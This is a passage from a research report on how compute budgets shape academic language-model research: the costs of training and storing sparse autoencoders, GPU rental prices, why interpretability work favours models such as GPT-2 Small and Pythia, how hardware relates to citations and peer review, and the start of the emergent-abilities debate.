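The two figures agree. Training a model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, so GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion tokens, took 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP, and 20% of that is 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. Gemma 2 9B trained on about 8 trillion tokens, which gives 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²² FLOP. Four A100s would need about 590 days to do this much computation at their listed speed. Lieberum and colleagues reached about half the listed speed of Google's own chips, and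 at half their listed speed the four A100s would take more than three years.

Storage is an equally serious obstacle. The project saved about 22.5 petabytes of activations, which would cost nearly $790,000 to store at the $140 that Khandelwal and colleagues list for a 4 TB drive. A university group could work through the model one place at a time and reuse the same 28 drives, for under $4,000, but it would have to regenerate the activations whenever it returned to an earlier layer. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

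Training a few SAEs is a much smaller job. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), one SAE trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100. Three recent papers report costs for larger parts of a project:

- *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to make SAE features more consistent, used 300 hours on an H800, the version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, for all its SAE training.
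- *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) used about 672 A100-hours to train the SAEs it reports for an image generator.
- *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used 1,000 to 1,200 hours on H200s, a later version of the H100 with more memory, for all the experiments it reports. This leaves out exploratory runs.

Four GPUs of the same type would finish these in about 3, 7 and 10 to 13 days. Each of the three cost less than two training runs of Pythia-1B. Storage needs are also falling. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) found that reusing a smaller stored set of activations, instead of training on fresh ones throughout, cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 in its experiments. The method depends on finding the point where more activations stop improving the SAE's reconstructions.

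A small budget is enough to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for one or a few layers of a model, but not a complete set for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers who want to trace a computation from the first layer to the last need something closer to a complete set, so they have a strong reason to choose a model for which a company has already trained one. Many of them choose Google's Gemma.

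The newer tools require more computing resources. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to Gemma 3 models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters, which involved storing about 110 petabytes of data (Google DeepMind, 2025). It includes cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of many layers together. Their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers they cover. *Gemma Scope 2* provides them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, so computing resources probably affect the choice of model even at Google.

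### Limits other than the number of GPUs

Waiting is one of several other limits on what researchers can do with a given number of GPUs. A respondent to Khandelwal and colleagues' survey reported queues of up to two or three days, and another said the wait was much longer before deadlines. If the researcher with the 20-run experiment had to queue for each run in turn, three-day waits would add 60 days, the same time as training a 160-million-parameter model in all 20 runs.

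AI researchers also share university machines with other departments. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored one such cluster for ten days, during which 150 users from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs. Chemistry reserved 38.2% of the GPU time and computer science 4.9%. This is a narrow sample, and the computer scientists may have had other machines.

Poor connections between machines also limit model size. A model too large for one machine has to be split across several, which exchange data at every training step. In the 2024 survey, 41% of respondents said that their cluster could not run jobs across machines. One said it was hard to fit models with more than 7 billion parameters without such connections. A department with eight separate machines with four GPUs each can run eight small experiments at once, but it can't combine the 32 GPUs to train one large model.

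Knowing how to tune training settings can matter as much as hardware. Pythia-1B took 18 days to train on four A100s with tuning and 41 days without it. Without tuning, the 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion-parameter models could not train on any of the machines tested. Choosing memory-saving settings at random is risky because the median combination was 2.3 times slower than the best. Khandelwal and colleagues released software that finds good settings in a few hours, so this part of the problem is fairly easy to solve.

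The engineering behind a project like Gemma Scope is harder to replace. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gigabyte of activations from disk every second. Lieberum and colleagues built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data. A PhD student with 110 TB of drives would have to build something similar or accept slower training.

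Some academic GPU time also goes unused. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (2026) predicts, but does not measure, average use below 30% where each researcher has a separate machine, because people train models intensively for a while and then stop to study the results. If this is roughly right, some universities could get more usable compute by sharing machines better, without buying any, though researchers would have to queue again.

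### Renting GPUs in 2026

Renting avoids the queues and gives access to newer GPUs, but it became more expensive in 2026. In mid-October, customers of specialised AI cloud companies were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, while the median advertised price across 34 providers was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

Other sources agree that prices rose but not on how much. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports increases since January of 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the newer B200, and that even the A100 costs more. These figures come from the data company Ornn via the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, cites figures from another data company, Silicon Data, that put the H100 at just under $2 an hour in January and nearly $3 by August.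 Silicon Data's figures for the B200 imply an increase of less than 20%, compared with Ornn's 120%. The two companies' H100 figures are closer to each other and more relevant to universities.

At $2.74 an hour, the 20-run experiment would cost about $11,000 with Pythia-160M, $42,000 with Pythia-1B and $363,000 with Pythia-6.9B. If H100 prices have risen by 35% since January, the Pythia-1B version would have cost about $31,000 then. The 12-hour SAE costs about $33, which almost any researcher with a cloud budget can afford.

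*The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times, describes cloud companies that now require customers to sign multi-year contracts and often to pay as much as 30% in advance. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract has risen 60% in a year. The report is about startups, but such terms suit universities even less, because the median research project lasts about four months.

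Higher rents strengthen the case for buying GPUs, but only for a group that keeps them busy. A machine with four H100s cost about $130,000 in September 2024. Leaving aside electricity and staff, renting four H100s at $2.74 an hour each would cost that much after 16 months of continuous use, or after about four and a half years if they were in use 30% of the time.

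## Which models researchers study, and why

University groups can run models far larger than any they could train, but much of the research on how language models work uses models with a few hundred million parameters, some of them more than five years old. A small budget is one possible reason, but several others would apply equally to a researcher with unlimited GPUs.

### Models as objects of study and as tools

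A linguist studying how a language model keeps track of a sentence's subject needs a model that handles grammar well and whose activations she can read. A small, old model may be enough. A sociologist who uses a model as a tool to sort 50,000 newspaper articles by topic wants accuracy at a low price, so he has little reason to keep an old model once a better one costs the same.

Tests of what AI can do fall in between. A doctor who checks whether chatbots can diagnose rare diseases studies the model, but only through its answers. Readers will probably take her results to describe current AI, so using an outdated model is a more serious flaw in her study than in the linguist's.

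### Models in research on how language models work

The most careful count covers research on syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) collects 337 articles, up to July 2025, that test how transformers handle syntax. Transformers are the architecture behind nearly all current language models. Of the 3,074 results recorded, 30% are for BERT, which Google released in 2018, and 58% are for BERT or one of its variants. The standard version of BERT has about 110 million parameters, less than a thousandth of the 160 billion that four A100s can hold.

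These are shares of results, so an article that tests BERT on 20 constructions counts more than one that tests a newer model on two. The number of articles also peaked in 2022, when BERT was more current. In later years most studies used causal models, which predict the next token from the text before it, as chatbots do, whereas BERT fills in missing words from the text on both sides. The 58% therefore reflects the accumulated literature better than what a syntax researcher would choose in 2026.

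Nobody seems to have made a similar count for interpretability as a whole. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say the vast majority of research on models' internal mechanisms has covered three families: convolutional networks for images (an older design), text models based on BERT, and text models based on GPT. This is an informed judgement by nearly 30 researchers from universities, companies and non-profit groups, but they give no numbers. The claim is also about model families rather than sizes, though their examples of GPT-based work include a study of GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, and one of a tiny transformer that learned modular addition.

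Interpretability researchers now study models of a wider range of sizes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field went from studying particular mechanisms, sometimes in toy models that do arithmetic, to using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *MIB* to compare methods for finding the parts of a model that carry out a task. Their choice of models gives a more concrete picture of which ones the field treats as standard. They picked four open-weight models to cover a range of sizes, families, capabilities and prominence in interpretability research. They also trained a fifth with a known mechanism, to check the methods against a right answer.

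| Model | Parameters | Choosing the right name | Multiple choice | Addition | Easy science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 92% | 6% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | 99% | 100% | 37% | 73% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 2 billion | 83% | 100% | 65% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | 71% | 92% | 96% | 93% |

*Accuracy reported by Mueller and colleagues, with no worked examples in the prompt.*

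The first task, indirect object identification, is one of the most studied in the field. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary".

GPT-2 Small fails the other three tasks. Mueller and colleagues note that analysing how a model does a task generally makes sense only if the model can do it, and that GPT-2 Small may work qualitatively differently from larger models. They describe it as extensively studied, which is probably why they included it. Qwen-2.5 0.5B scores higher in every column, but they note that few researchers have studied it.

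A shortage of GPUs cannot explain that difference. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-2 Small takes about 0.25 GB of memory and the Qwen model about 1 GB, so both run on a laptop. Even the largest of the four models, at 16 GB, fits on one 24 GB desktop GPU.

### Models in the rest of science

Scientists who use models as tools replace them more quickly. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. She used a language model to sort the citations, and classed 22,504 papers as using a cited model to produce a result, not just mentioning it in passing.

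Use of a typical model rises after release, peaks and then declines. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years and models from 2022 after about two. On average, time to peak use fell by 27% with each later year of release, and lifespan fell by 23%. Trišović defines lifespan as the time for which use stays above half its peak.

Some of this shortening could arise because the data stop at the end of 2025. They cannot include a peak four years after release for a model released in 2023, and Trišović leaves out models whose use is still rising. When she repeated the analysis with different minimum model ages, the effect weakened only modestly.

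Model size explains little of the pattern. With size held constant, the time to peak still fell by 30% a year. Among models released in the same year, size had no consistent effect on how long scientists kept using them, and larger models tended to attract more users. If small budgets were the main influence on which models scientists used, small models should have been more popular, but many scientists use large models through a company's service and need no GPUs. Trišović suggests that large models are popular partly because researchers benchmark them, so some of the 22,504 papers must study the model they use.

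In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 evaluations of what models can do in applied fields such as medicine, law, education and coding, published between 2022 and April 2026. For each evaluation, they compared the most capable model tested with the most capable model publicly available when the test took place. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150.

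The median gap across the 12,668 comparable papers was 10.45 points. For scale, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier. The gap is growing by an estimated four points a year.

Most of these comparisons use an estimated test date, because only 18.4% of the papers with available full text say when the test took place. In the 746 papers that give a date and test a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline figure. Estimating the date too late makes the gap look larger, because the best available model improves over time. The smaller figure has firmer evidence behind it, but it may not be typical, because researchers who record their test dates may be more careful to use recent models. By either figure, the median paper tested a model behind the frontier.

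Gringras and Salahshoor write that they do not know why researchers chose the models they did. Some of the gap comes from papers that tested a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Price or lack of access could explain such choices, but the number of GPUs in a department could not, because neither model runs on the researcher's own hardware.

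### Explanations other than compute

Graichen and colleagues attribute the focus on BERT to its early availability, strong performance for its time and suitability for many kinds of question. Models that attract research early tend to stay widely studied, because each new paper on a model gives later researchers another result to build on.

Being released first explains why researchers chose the GPT-2 family better than it explains which size they chose. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters. That model takes up around 3 GB at two bytes per parameter, so neither its release date nor its memory needs would have stopped researchers from making it the standard model.

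A researcher who wants to check an earlier finding has to start with the same model. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) replicates a study of how models handle facts and statements that contradict them. The replication used the original two models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-6.9B, and added Llama-3.1 8B to see whether the findings held there. It used TransformerLens, a software library for inspecting the internal workings of language models, for all three. Using a model the library doesn't support would have required extra programming before the first experiment.

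Interpretability tools support GPT-2 Small particularly well. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which studies GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task, appeared seven years after the model's release. The paper cites TransformerLens, Neuronpedia (an open platform for interpretability research), and a free set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) covering every layer of the model. Researchers who prefer a newer model may have to train the SAEs first.

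Compute can therefore affect the choice indirectly. If the people who built the first tools chose GPT-2 Small because it was cheap to work with, a researcher who now chooses it for its tools is still affected by the budgets of several years ago. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods for describing a model's components in words, notes that researchers often pay for a commercial model to write and score the descriptions, on top of the cost of training SAEs. It calls the combined costs a barrier, particularly in academic settings.

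Researchers who study how a behaviour develops during training need checkpoints from throughout that training. If a developer keeps a model's checkpoints private, outsiders cannot get them, however many GPUs they have. This is a good reason to choose Pythia, which offers 154 checkpoints per model, many from the earliest steps. Without public checkpoints, researchers would have to train a model themselves, which again depends on how much compute they have.

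Even a researcher with plenty of GPUs saves time by using a small model. Suppose she wants to test each of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on as it processes each new one. For each head, she switches it off and runs the model on 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens. On an A100 running at a tenth of its listed speed, the full test takes about 20 seconds for GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, and about three hours for Llama-3.1 8B, which has 1,024.

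Three hours is manageable, but it is a long wait for someone still debugging the experiment. Testing every pair of heads would take 26 minutes on GPT-2 Small and about two months on the Llama model. Faster methods estimate these effects from a few runs, and Mueller and colleagues found that such methods were among the best at locating the important components. For exhaustive tests, though, the computing time makes the smaller model more practical even when the larger one fits easily in memory.

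Research and review are slow, so a model that was new when an experiment began can be old when the paper appears. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, tested this explanation on 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. For each study, they calculated how long the newest model mentioned had been available at publication. The average rose from about four months in early 2023 to about 18 months in mid-2026.

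Randomised trials take longer than other empirical studies, and the models they used were about 14 months older. A lag caused by the length of the research would appear in every model family, but among studies of families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other studies. The difference came from trials of families no longer in development. Such families were used in 62% of trials, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of the models their teams select.

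That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A model family can be discontinued while a trial is running, so a team that chose GPT-3.5 in 2023 and published in 2025 would count as having selected a discontinued family, even though the model became outdated during the delay. The key comparison also includes only 22 trials. Slow research may still explain much of the lag, but compute explains little of it for a model like GPT-3.5, because hospital teams use it through a company's service and would use its successors the same way.

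### Reasons that researchers give

Some papers explain their choice of model. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, wanted to know why language models get better at predicting human reading times for part of training, then level off or get worse. The predictions rely on people spending longer on words to which a model assigns a low probability. They suspected that the turning point comes when attention heads rapidly take on specialised roles, which happens early in training.

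One group of researchers relied mainly on Pythia, an open family of language models, partly because, as they wrote, "training LLMs is expensive". They also needed downloadable models of several sizes with early checkpoints, and Pythia was the only family they knew of that offered all of these. They left out BLOOM, another open family, because its first public checkpoints probably came after the change they wanted to observe.

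Aoyama and Wilcox also trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 10 billion tokens, which took about 70 hours per run on a single A6000 GPU. They made some of these models tiny because a model with no attention layers cannot develop specialised heads and so can serve as a control. When the one-layer and two-layer models' match with human reading declined, the control's did not.

The compute needed to study larger models depends on how much of the training run a study has to cover. Based on the timings in *$100K or 100 Days*, a full run of Pythia-6.9B would take 170 days on four A100s. The first 10 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the total, would take about six days, which a well-equipped university group could manage. Ten runs of this length, enough to compare several batch sizes as Aoyama and Wilcox did with their small models, would take about two months.

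Cost had less to do with the choice of models in *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025). Rivière and Trott looked for attention heads that help a model tell apart the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They first measured how well nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, matched human judgements of whether two uses of a word are related, then chose two of the models for closer analysis.

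The researchers chose the 14-million-parameter model as a "model organism" for developing their protocol, much as biologists work out a technique on fruit flies. The second model, with 410 million parameters, was easy to work with and explained 92% as much of the variation in human judgements as the largest model, with about 3% of its parameters. The researchers had enough GPUs to run a larger model, since their hardware included a DGX-H200, an NVIDIA machine with eight data-centre GPUs, and they had already run the 12-billion-parameter model on the same task.

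Small models are easier to work with partly because they have fewer attention heads to examine. The 14-million-parameter model has 24, the 410-million-parameter one has 384 and the largest has 1,440. A person has to do some of this work, looking at what a head does and deciding which sentences would test it. But the heads that Rivière and Trott found in the smallest model were much more sensitive to changes in wording than those in the 410-million-parameter one.

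Two papers on the same model family cannot show how common each reason is. Authors also write these explanations after the work is done, and by then they may have found a better justification for a choice they first made for convenience.

### How to isolate the effect of compute

No published study appears to have compared model sizes in interpretability papers across authors' employers or budgets, so it is unclear whether university researchers study smaller models than company researchers who use the same methods, or how much smaller. Graichen and colleagues have published their database of syntax articles, so someone could add the authors' affiliations and hardware to it. The most useful data for each paper would be the number of GPUs the team could have used, the number it did use, and the size and release date of the largest model whose activations it analysed.

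If university and company researchers study different models, that alone doesn't show that compute is the reason. Company researchers can study their employer's own models, and they have different reasons to publish. Many of them also have to compete for chips.

A better test would give extra compute to some researchers and not to other, similar researchers. Programmes that award GPU time by ranking applications come close to this, because applicants just above and just below the cut-off are probably similar. A study could follow both groups for two years. If compute determines which models they study, the winners should move to larger models than the applicants who narrowly missed out. If comparability and tools matter more, the winners should run more experiments on the same models. The study would have to separate projects that train models from those that analyse finished ones, since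 extra GPUs matter much more for training. Its results would apply only to researchers who apply for more compute.

Tool releases allow a similar test without any change in researchers' hardware. In 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, which gave researchers hundreds of ready-made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Gemma 2. Comparing the change in the number of papers on Gemma 2 after the release with the change for open-weight models of similar size and age would give an estimate of how much tools affect which models researchers study.

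The simplest way to check whether a lack of compute explains which models researchers study would be to look only at models that fit on one desktop GPU. Such a GPU has enough memory for any of them and is fast enough for most analyses of a trained model. If researchers choosing among these models still picked GPT-2 Small over newer ones with under a billion parameters, their own lack of compute could not be the main reason.

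## Whether journals and conferences reward larger experiments

A small budget pushes researchers towards smaller models, but publishing could push them towards larger ones if reviewers distrust small experiments or readers ignore them. *The Quiet Crisis in Computer Science Academia*, a personal blog post from 2026, argues that experimental scale has become the "primary currency of credibility", so that a new idea tested modestly loses out to an old one tested on eight datasets. The post has no data on reviews. Studies of published papers find a weak link between hardware and recognition. These studies all cover conferences, which matter more than journals in machine learning.

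### The hardware behind published papers

*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, by Chen, Bao and colleagues, is the most detailed study of hardware and recognition. They used a language model to extract GPU details from 13,921 papers in the main programmes of three language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL) between 2020 and 2025. For each paper, they took the largest set of GPUs mentioned and multiplied the number of GPUs by their listed speed. The median rose from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, nearly 14-fold.

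The number of GPUs changed much less. Among papers that give a count, 49.5% used one or two GPUs in 2020 and 35.9% did in 2025, when only 11.7% used nine or more. The 2025 median is almost exactly the listed speed of four A100s, so a university group with four A100s is in the middle of the range at these conferences, and one with four older or cheaper GPUs is below it.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, by Hao, Huang and colleagues, found a similar scale in 5,889 papers on foundation models (large models that people adapt to many tasks) accepted at eight conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large numbers. Only 13.3% of the papers were mainly about pre-training, and these used significantly more GPUs than papers about fine-tuning or running models.

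Llama was the most used model family, ahead of OpenAI's GPT models. This ranking is approximate, because a language model extracted it using a list that named Llama but put Alibaba's Qwen under "others". The ranking also does not show which sizes researchers used, since Llama includes models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

### How closely citations follow hardware

Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total computing power in their sample. These papers received 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If hardware made no difference, they would have received about 20% of each.

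Among papers in the top fifth by hardware, 14.5% were in the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of other papers. Even so, over 70% of the most cited papers came from outside that fifth.

These comparisons mix papers on different topics from different years. Chen and colleagues therefore also estimated the link in a regression on 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that controlled for conference, year, topic, number of authors and number of organisations. Their main measure was a paper's citation rank among papers from the same year on the same topic.

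| Outcome | Change with ten times the hardware | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Citation rank within year and topic | +3.52 percentile points | 1.27 to 5.77 |
| Citation rank within field, by the OpenAlex database | +1.26 percentile points | −0.46 to 2.98 |
| Expected number of citations | +61% | +36% to +91% |
| Chance of being in the most cited tenth | +3.84 percentage points | 1.14 to 6.53 |
| Chance of winning an award | +0.86 percentage points | −0.02 to 1.74 |

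*Estimates by Chen and colleagues. The award figures use 5,357 papers from 2020 to 2025.*

A rise of 3.52 percentile points would move a paper from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th. The 61% increase in citations looks much larger because a few very highly cited papers weigh heavily in the count. Hardware may therefore matter more for the few widely cited papers than for a typical one.

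Adding hardware to the regression accounted for an extra 0.42% of the variation in citation rank (R² rose by 0.0042). In a slightly smaller sample, adding the authors' and institutions' track records accounted for about an extra 4.4%, more than ten times as much.

Papers that used ten times as many GPUs had 1.7 times the odds of winning an award, but using newer GPUs made no clear difference. Only 111 of the 5,357 papers won an award, so a few different committee decisions could change this estimate.

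### What missing hardware reports do to these results

In Chen and colleagues' collection, 38.5% of the papers give both the type and the number of GPUs. The share rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025, so the 2020 median describes a small minority of that year's papers. Some of the apparent growth in hardware could come from a change in who reports it. Chen and colleagues found that company involvement and collaboration added very little to predicting which papers report hardware, once they allowed for year, conference and topic. They could not check whether authors with unusually large or small machines report them less often.

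A study that only sends questions to a closed model usually has no GPUs to report, although the company that runs the model may use a great deal of compute to answer. Chen and colleagues treat such papers as missing data rather than as using zero compute. As these studies become more common, reported GPU counts cover less of the compute behind published research.

GPU counts are scarcer still in Hao and colleagues' data, which have them for about one paper in six, partly because the language model that extracted them missed some. Of the 288 papers whose authors gave a GPU count in the survey, two researchers found a count in 172, and the language model found one in 116. The median of four GPUs therefore rests on a small part of the 5,889 papers. It may also be too low, because authors who answered the survey had often used more GPUs than their papers reported.

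The reports also often leave out time. Chen and colleagues would record the same figure for eight A100s whether they ran for an hour or for three months. Of the 240 papers they read that report GPUs, only 92 gave any information about use, such as running time or number of runs. If these errors are roughly random, they weaken the measured link between compute and citations. The 0.0042 is therefore good evidence that the hardware a paper reports predicts little about its citations, but weaker evidence that the compute used matters little.

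### Why the link is not an effect of compute

Researchers with more GPUs differ from others in ways that also attract citations. They more often work at well-known institutions or with companies, and their earlier papers have more readers. When Chen and colleagues controlled for track records and collaboration, the link in the smaller sample fell from 3.13 to 2.74 percentile points. Differences they could not measure, such as a group's engineering skill or how well it publicises its work, could account for some or all of the rest.

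Topic is another possible cause. Research on AI agents and code models uses more hardware than research on syntax. Chen and colleagues compare papers only within 29 broad topics, and within a topic such as language modelling, the most fashionable questions may need the most GPUs and attract the most citations. Giving more GPUs to someone working on a less popular question would not change how many people read about it.

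Selection could also hide an effect, because the citation analysis included only papers that had passed review. If reviewers judge small experiments more harshly, the papers they accept with small experiments must be unusually good in other respects, and their citations would make hardware look less important than it was during review. Finding out whether reviewers prefer larger experiments therefore requires comparing accepted papers with rejected ones.

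### Accepted and rejected papers

Of the eight conferences that Hao and colleagues studied, only ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, publishes its rejected submissions. They compared accepted ICLR papers with just over 600 rejected or withdrawn ones. On average, the rejected or withdrawn papers used fewer GPUs and had fewer authors, but the distributions for the two groups were very similar.

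This comparison could easily miss a moderate difference because the sample is small. If rejected papers reported GPU counts as rarely as the others, it includes only about 100 of them. Hao and colleagues also removed 123 rejected papers that other conferences in their data later accepted, which probably left weaker papers in the rejected group and made a difference easier to find. Their introduction links greater GPU access to higher acceptance rates at all eight conferences, but they have rejected papers from only one, so their evidence doesn't support that claim.

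In Chen and colleagues' data, the median paper in a conference's main programme used four GPUs. The median was two in the conference's Findings series, which publishes papers that passed review but did not get a place in the main programme. The gap in total speed was smaller, at 455 trillion FLOP per second against 360 trillion. This fits a mild preference for larger experiments, but the medians do not account for topic, year or company authors.

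Scale plays a modest role in reviews. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, analysed more than 74,000 reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Reviewers tended to fault low-rated papers for their writing, experiments and methods, and to praise high-rated ones for novelty and sound methods. A complaint about experiments can concern their size, a missing comparison or a flawed test.

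### Reviewers who ask for more

The best survey evidence on how often reviewers request experiments that researchers can't afford dates from July 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023) reports responses from 312 language-processing researchers. In the three years before the survey, reviewers had asked 30.1% of them for experiments that were too expensive for their budget, and had asked most of that group more than once. Of those who judged the requests, 65.9% thought them unjustified. Authors are not neutral judges of their reviewers, and people who had received such requests may have been more likely to answer the survey.

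About a third of respondents (34.3%) often or always felt that the community would have valued their work more if they'd had more compute, while 31.4% rarely or never felt this. University and company researchers did not differ significantly in how often reviewers asked them for expensive experiments. Most respondents (83.7%) wanted reviewers to explain what evidence an extra experiment would add. Lee and colleagues also report that in 2022 EMNLP created a separate track for research on efficient methods, after 89.8% of respondents said they would consider submitting to one.

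More recent evidence is less direct. In the survey behind *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), about 33% agreed that open reviewing (public reviews) compels them to run extra, unnecessary experiments or analyses, and about 29% disagreed. The question did not mention cost. Respondents who complained about ICLR's discussion period mostly blamed its many rounds of replies rather than its openness.

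Some reviewers push authors to use less compute. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compares human reviews of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions with reviews generated by three commercial language models. Human reviewers more often criticised a method's computational efficiency and resource needs, while requests for missing comparisons with other methods were more common in the generated reviews. If reviewers rely more on AI, authors may get more requests for comparisons, which would require more runs but not necessarily larger models.

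Conferences differ in what they tell reviewers about compute. According to Hao and colleagues, the reviewer guides for NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML do not specifically mention compute. The organisers of COLM, a conference on language modelling, ask reviewers to remember that most researchers lack large-scale compute. They accept that some small-scale results will not hold in larger models, but argue that nobody will find out which ones do unless the conference takes a chance on them.

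### What this means for a group with four GPUs

For a group that analyses models that are already trained, reviewers' requests for larger experiments rarely conflict with limited compute. Four A100s can hold a model with 70 billion parameters, so checking a result in a larger model may take a few days. If the behaviour can be tested just by asking the model questions, the group can also pay to use a closed model.

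Requests for more training runs are harder to meet, mainly because authors have little time to respond. ICLR 2025 initially gave authors about two weeks to reply to reviews, then extended the deadline. Kargaran and colleagues found that nearly a third of the first replies sent between the 7th and 13th days led to a higher score, while those sent near the deadline or later did so less often. Of the papers whose average score rose at least slightly, 55.7% were accepted, compared with 7.8% of those whose scores did not change, although better papers are also more likely to have their scores raised.

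Four A100s could train Pythia-410M once in that time, but not Pythia-1B, according to Khandelwal and colleagues' timings. A group that expects reviewers to ask for a larger model has to train it before submitting, choose a question that does not need training, or argue that the small model is enough. Requests for larger models may therefore lead small groups to avoid training experiments altogether, but no study has measured this.

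Buying more GPUs to gain citations makes little sense for a group with four A100s. Adding four more would cost about $76,000 at 2024 prices. By Chen and colleagues' main estimate, doubling the hardware is associated with a rise of about one percentile point in citation rank, and some of that probably reflects other differences between groups. The possible gain in acceptance is less certain but could matter more, since a rejection can delay a paper by months. In training experiments, the budget therefore usually determines the size of the model.

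Interpretability researchers still publish on GPT-2 Small, although they could easily run much larger models. Pressure from reviewers should affect researchers' choices most clearly when larger models are this easy to run. Reviewers in this field, at least, therefore do not seem to demand size for its own sake.

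## Findings that appear only in large models

Reviewers may accept experiments on small models, but even careful ones cannot reveal findings that appear only in large models. A finding is scale-dependent if it appears, disappears or changes form as model size or training compute grows. How much a small budget limits a researcher depends on how many important findings are scale-dependent, and on how long university hardware remains too weak to study them.

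### Three kinds of scale-dependent finding

Some behaviours appear only above a certain level of capability. In Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-2 Small could not add but Llama-3.1 8B could, so researchers cannot use the smaller model to study how language models add.

In other cases, small and large models do the same task in different ways. For example, both may complete "The capital of France is" correctly but rely on different layers. An accurate account of how the small model does the task would then be wrong for the large one.

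Other findings appear only when researchers compare many models of different sizes. The best known are scaling laws, which relate a model's size or training compute to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is training compute, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

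| Finding | Training the models | Running them | Looking inside them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour missing in small models | Too slow if it first appears above about a billion parameters | Possible, on the group's GPUs or through a company's service | Possible for open-weight models only |
| Mechanism that changes form with size | Possible at the small end | Possible | Possible if a developer has released several sizes of one family |
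| Regularity across many sizes | Possible at the small end, with few repeats | Possible if a developer has released a whole family | Possible on the same condition |

*What a university group with four A100 GPUs can do.*

Training is the main obstacle. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to revise the earlier scaling laws. Four A100s would need about nine months just to train five sizes of Pythia once each.

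### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. On arithmetic problems, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at 68 billion. If this was right, a group that could only train small models could not use them to predict which abilities would emerge in larger ones.

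Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), at Stanford, argued instead in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps in ability came from how the models were scored. A pass-or-fail score gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so steady improvement doesn't show until the model gets almost everything right.

If an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

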